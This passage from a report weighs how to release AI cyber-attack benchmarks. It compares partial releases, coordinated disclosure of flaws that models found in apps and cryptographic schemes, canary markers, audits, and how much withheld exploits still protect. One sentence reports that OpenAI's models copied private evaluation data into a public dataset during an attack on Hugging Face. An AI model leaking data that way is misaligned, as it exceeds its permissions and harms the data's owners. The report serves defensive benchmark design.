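Scores are the safest part to release, but detailed ones can still reveal sensitive information. *MobileCybench* reports how many flaws the models found in each named app, including apps whose flaws are not yet public. Heldt and colleagues avoided this by using code labels. Anyone can recalculate their tables from the anonymised results, but outsiders cannot check whether a grade was right. For example, the researchers discarded two results from one experiment because the tests were faulty, and outsiders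 could not have discovered those faults from the tables alone.

The next table compares three partial releases.

| | Released | Withheld | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MobileCybench* | Harness, 13 app environments, 495 probes and five flaws that were already public | The models' exploits, the run logs and the other catalogued flaws | They would give attackers working exploits for the tested versions |
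| *PLCBench* (planned) | Framework, simulated processes, scoring rules, edited prompts, results and redacted timelines | Details of successful attacks on particular targets | Someone could replay the attacks directly |
| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymised results, analysis scripts and hashes (file fingerprints that reveal any later change) | Software, exploit instructions, patches and logs | Disclosure was unfinished, and future models could learn the solutions |

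### When a test finds something new

Building or running a benchmark of attack skill can uncover flaws that nobody knew about, and the designers then have to decide whom to tell. While building and running *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported flaws and reported each one to the affected app's maintainers. By the time of the paper, maintainers had patched seven and acknowledged five more, and six of the flaws had entries in the public register of software flaws. The paper describes only the flaws that are already public and gives totals for the rest, which the researchers will add to the benchmark as fixes come out. Wang and colleagues also promise to withhold any new flaws found with *ExploitGym* until a patch exists, but for no longer than 90 days.

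This follows the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, but the released *MobileCybench* environments may still contain unfixed flaws. The models had found 19 of the 24 flaws in the researchers' catalogue in 500 runs that cost $6,973 in total, and other people could now repeat those runs. The apps are open source, so attackers could have searched them anyway, and the release adds only the set-up and the probes. It would still have been safer to hold back each app's environment until its maintainers had fixed the reported flaws, since a slow maintainer would then have delayed the release of only one environment.

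Cryptographic schemes raise a different problem because the flaw may be in the mathematics. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the secret key of SpoC, a scheme designed for small devices. Mythos 5 also found an error in a published security proof for another scheme, KINDI, and used it to recover a key. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes both weaknesses, which were new as far as Fluri and colleagues know. NIST had not chosen either scheme as a standard, so publishing the weaknesses put few people at risk, and it warned anyone considering using the schemes.

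HAWK needed more care because NIST was still considering it as a standard for digital signatures. Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list when it published the results on July 28. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers then withdrew the scheme.

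Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) links this discovery to *CryptanalysisBench*, but the connection seems looser than the post suggests. Anthropic describes the benchmark as a way for others to keep studying the subject. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the benchmark tested Mythos 5, while the HAWK and AES attacks came from Mythos Preview.

None of these discoveries affected a cipher in wide use. *CryptanalysisBench* also includes AES and other deployed ciphers, and a practical attack on one of those would be far harder to handle. Replacing a cipher can take years, since it may be built into hardware, and an attacker who had stored old messages might be able to read them. A 90-day delay would be much too short. Anthropic says that academics, governments and industry will need to help decide how to respond to such a discovery. Before the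 first run, a team that tests models on deployed ciphers should at least agree on whom to tell about a successful attack and who will decide when to publish it.

### Openness and secrecy

Much of what researchers know about faulty benchmarks comes from people who could inspect them. The BenchJack audit required examining the benchmarks' code, and so did finding the faulty puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. If those benchmarks had been private, developers might still be relying on incorrect scores.

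Defenders can also use openly released benchmarks. Companies that run bug bounty programmes have received more than twice as many reports since early 2026, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues, and some programmes have stopped paying rewards. A maintainer could run each reported exploit against a set of probes to see what damage it does, and deal with the worst first. Designers of new cryptographic schemes can use *CryptanalysisBench* to look for weaknesses before anyone depends on the schemes.

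The argument for secrecy is strongest where publication would ruin the test or give readers a working attack. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and the UK's AISI both keep test items hidden. Heldt and colleagues describe a "reproducibility dilemma" in which publishing tasks and solutions lets others repeat a study but also lets future models remember or look up the answers.

A hidden test requires trust in whoever runs it, and it may not stay hidden. Heldt and colleagues note that during the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Designers should consider how much harm a private file would cause if it leaked, and avoid creating the most dangerous files when a probe or a harmless substitute would work.

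For flaws with widely installed patches, the case for releasing tasks, environments and scorers seems stronger than the case against. The main objection is that they could be used in training, but that harm is probably small compared with leaving errors undiscovered. For unfixed flaws and hazardous biological answers, the case against release is stronger because nobody can take back a published file.

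### Delays, vetted access, markers and auditors

Delaying release works well when the danger is temporary. Outsiders can eventually check old scores, and a designer who regularly replaces the tasks can publish each set after retiring it. As the Firefox exploits showed, the delay should last until most users have installed the fix.

Under vetted access, approved researchers can see files that the public cannot. Heldt and colleagues invite others to request controlled access to their environments and promise to help them reproduce the study in full, subject to disclosure and safeguards. This lets outsiders properly check the work, provided that the original team does not turn away its critics. An independent body could decide who gets access, but it would need money and staff. Vetting also tends to favour well-known institutions over students and researchers in other countries, and each additional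 copy of a file increases the risk of a leak.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a benchmark. AI companies can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the marker, it has probably trained on at least one marked file. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, popularised the method.

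Markers take little effort to add and are worth including, but they work only if the company training the model cooperates. They also fail when somebody copies a task without its marker, for instance into a blog post explaining the solution. They don't stop a person from reading the file or a model from finding it online during a test. A marker even makes the material easier to find for a developer who wants to train a model to attack.

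Outside auditors could examine everything and publish only their conclusions. They could check a random sample of successes instead of reading every log. If they find no mistakes in *n* successes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 5 per cent for 60 successes and 1 per cent for 300. *MobileCybench* had only 124 successful runs, so an auditor could check every one that still has a log. The audit would be more credible if the auditor could publish bad results without the designer's permission.

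These measures work better together. A team could publish its harness and patched tasks with markers, give an auditor the logs, and release the remaining exploits once most users are safe. It should arrange this before running the test, to avoid the problem with the H5N1 papers.

### Whether withholding an exploit still helps

Withholding an exploit helps less if a model can write it from public information. In *MobileCybench*, GPT-5.6 Sol read the security advisory for a flaw that had been public since 2023 and built a working exploit. Hiding the source code would not have helped much either. Across all the models, attacks succeeded in 28.8 per cent of cases when the models had only a scrambled copy of the app, and in 32.8 per cent when they also had the source code. Models with the source code also had freer internet access, which may explain some of the difference.

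Fluri and colleagues measured more directly how much a published attack helps. They gave three models the same 49 breakable schemes again, this time with a paper or note describing a known attack on each.

| Model | Broken without the description | Broken with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 of 49 | 44 of 49 |

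Opus 4.8 broke nine more schemes with the descriptions, but Mythos 5 broke only two more. Extra time helped Mythos 5 more than the descriptions did. It broke 47 schemes without descriptions when it had 16 hours per scheme instead of two. Most of its difficulty was in turning a known idea into working code.

These figures probably understate the value of a finished exploit. The models received descriptions rather than code, and in nearly half of the successful cases they never opened the file. They may also have memorized some of the attacks during training, so the first column doesn't show what they could do without prior knowledge.

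An experiment with a newer attack suggests that withholding the hardest solutions can still protect them. In May 2026, cryptographers published an attack on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. It can recover a secret from 15 observations in about an hour. Fluri and colleagues tested six models whose training data apparently predated that paper. Two of them succeeded with 25 observations, using a simpler method, but none did with 15, so these models would not have matched the published attack if the cryptographers had kept it private.

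For ordinary software flaws, withholding an exploit mainly delays attackers, and the delay shrinks as models improve. The delay is still valuable if maintainers use it to get the fix to users. It also matters more against attackers with weaker models or little money, who gain most from a finished exploit. The fix can also reveal the attack, as it did with Firefox. In one case that Heldt and colleagues reviewed, the attacking model read a repair that had stopped the original exploit and found a way around it. A hazardous biological protocol has no patch for a model to study, so withholding it may remain useful for longer.
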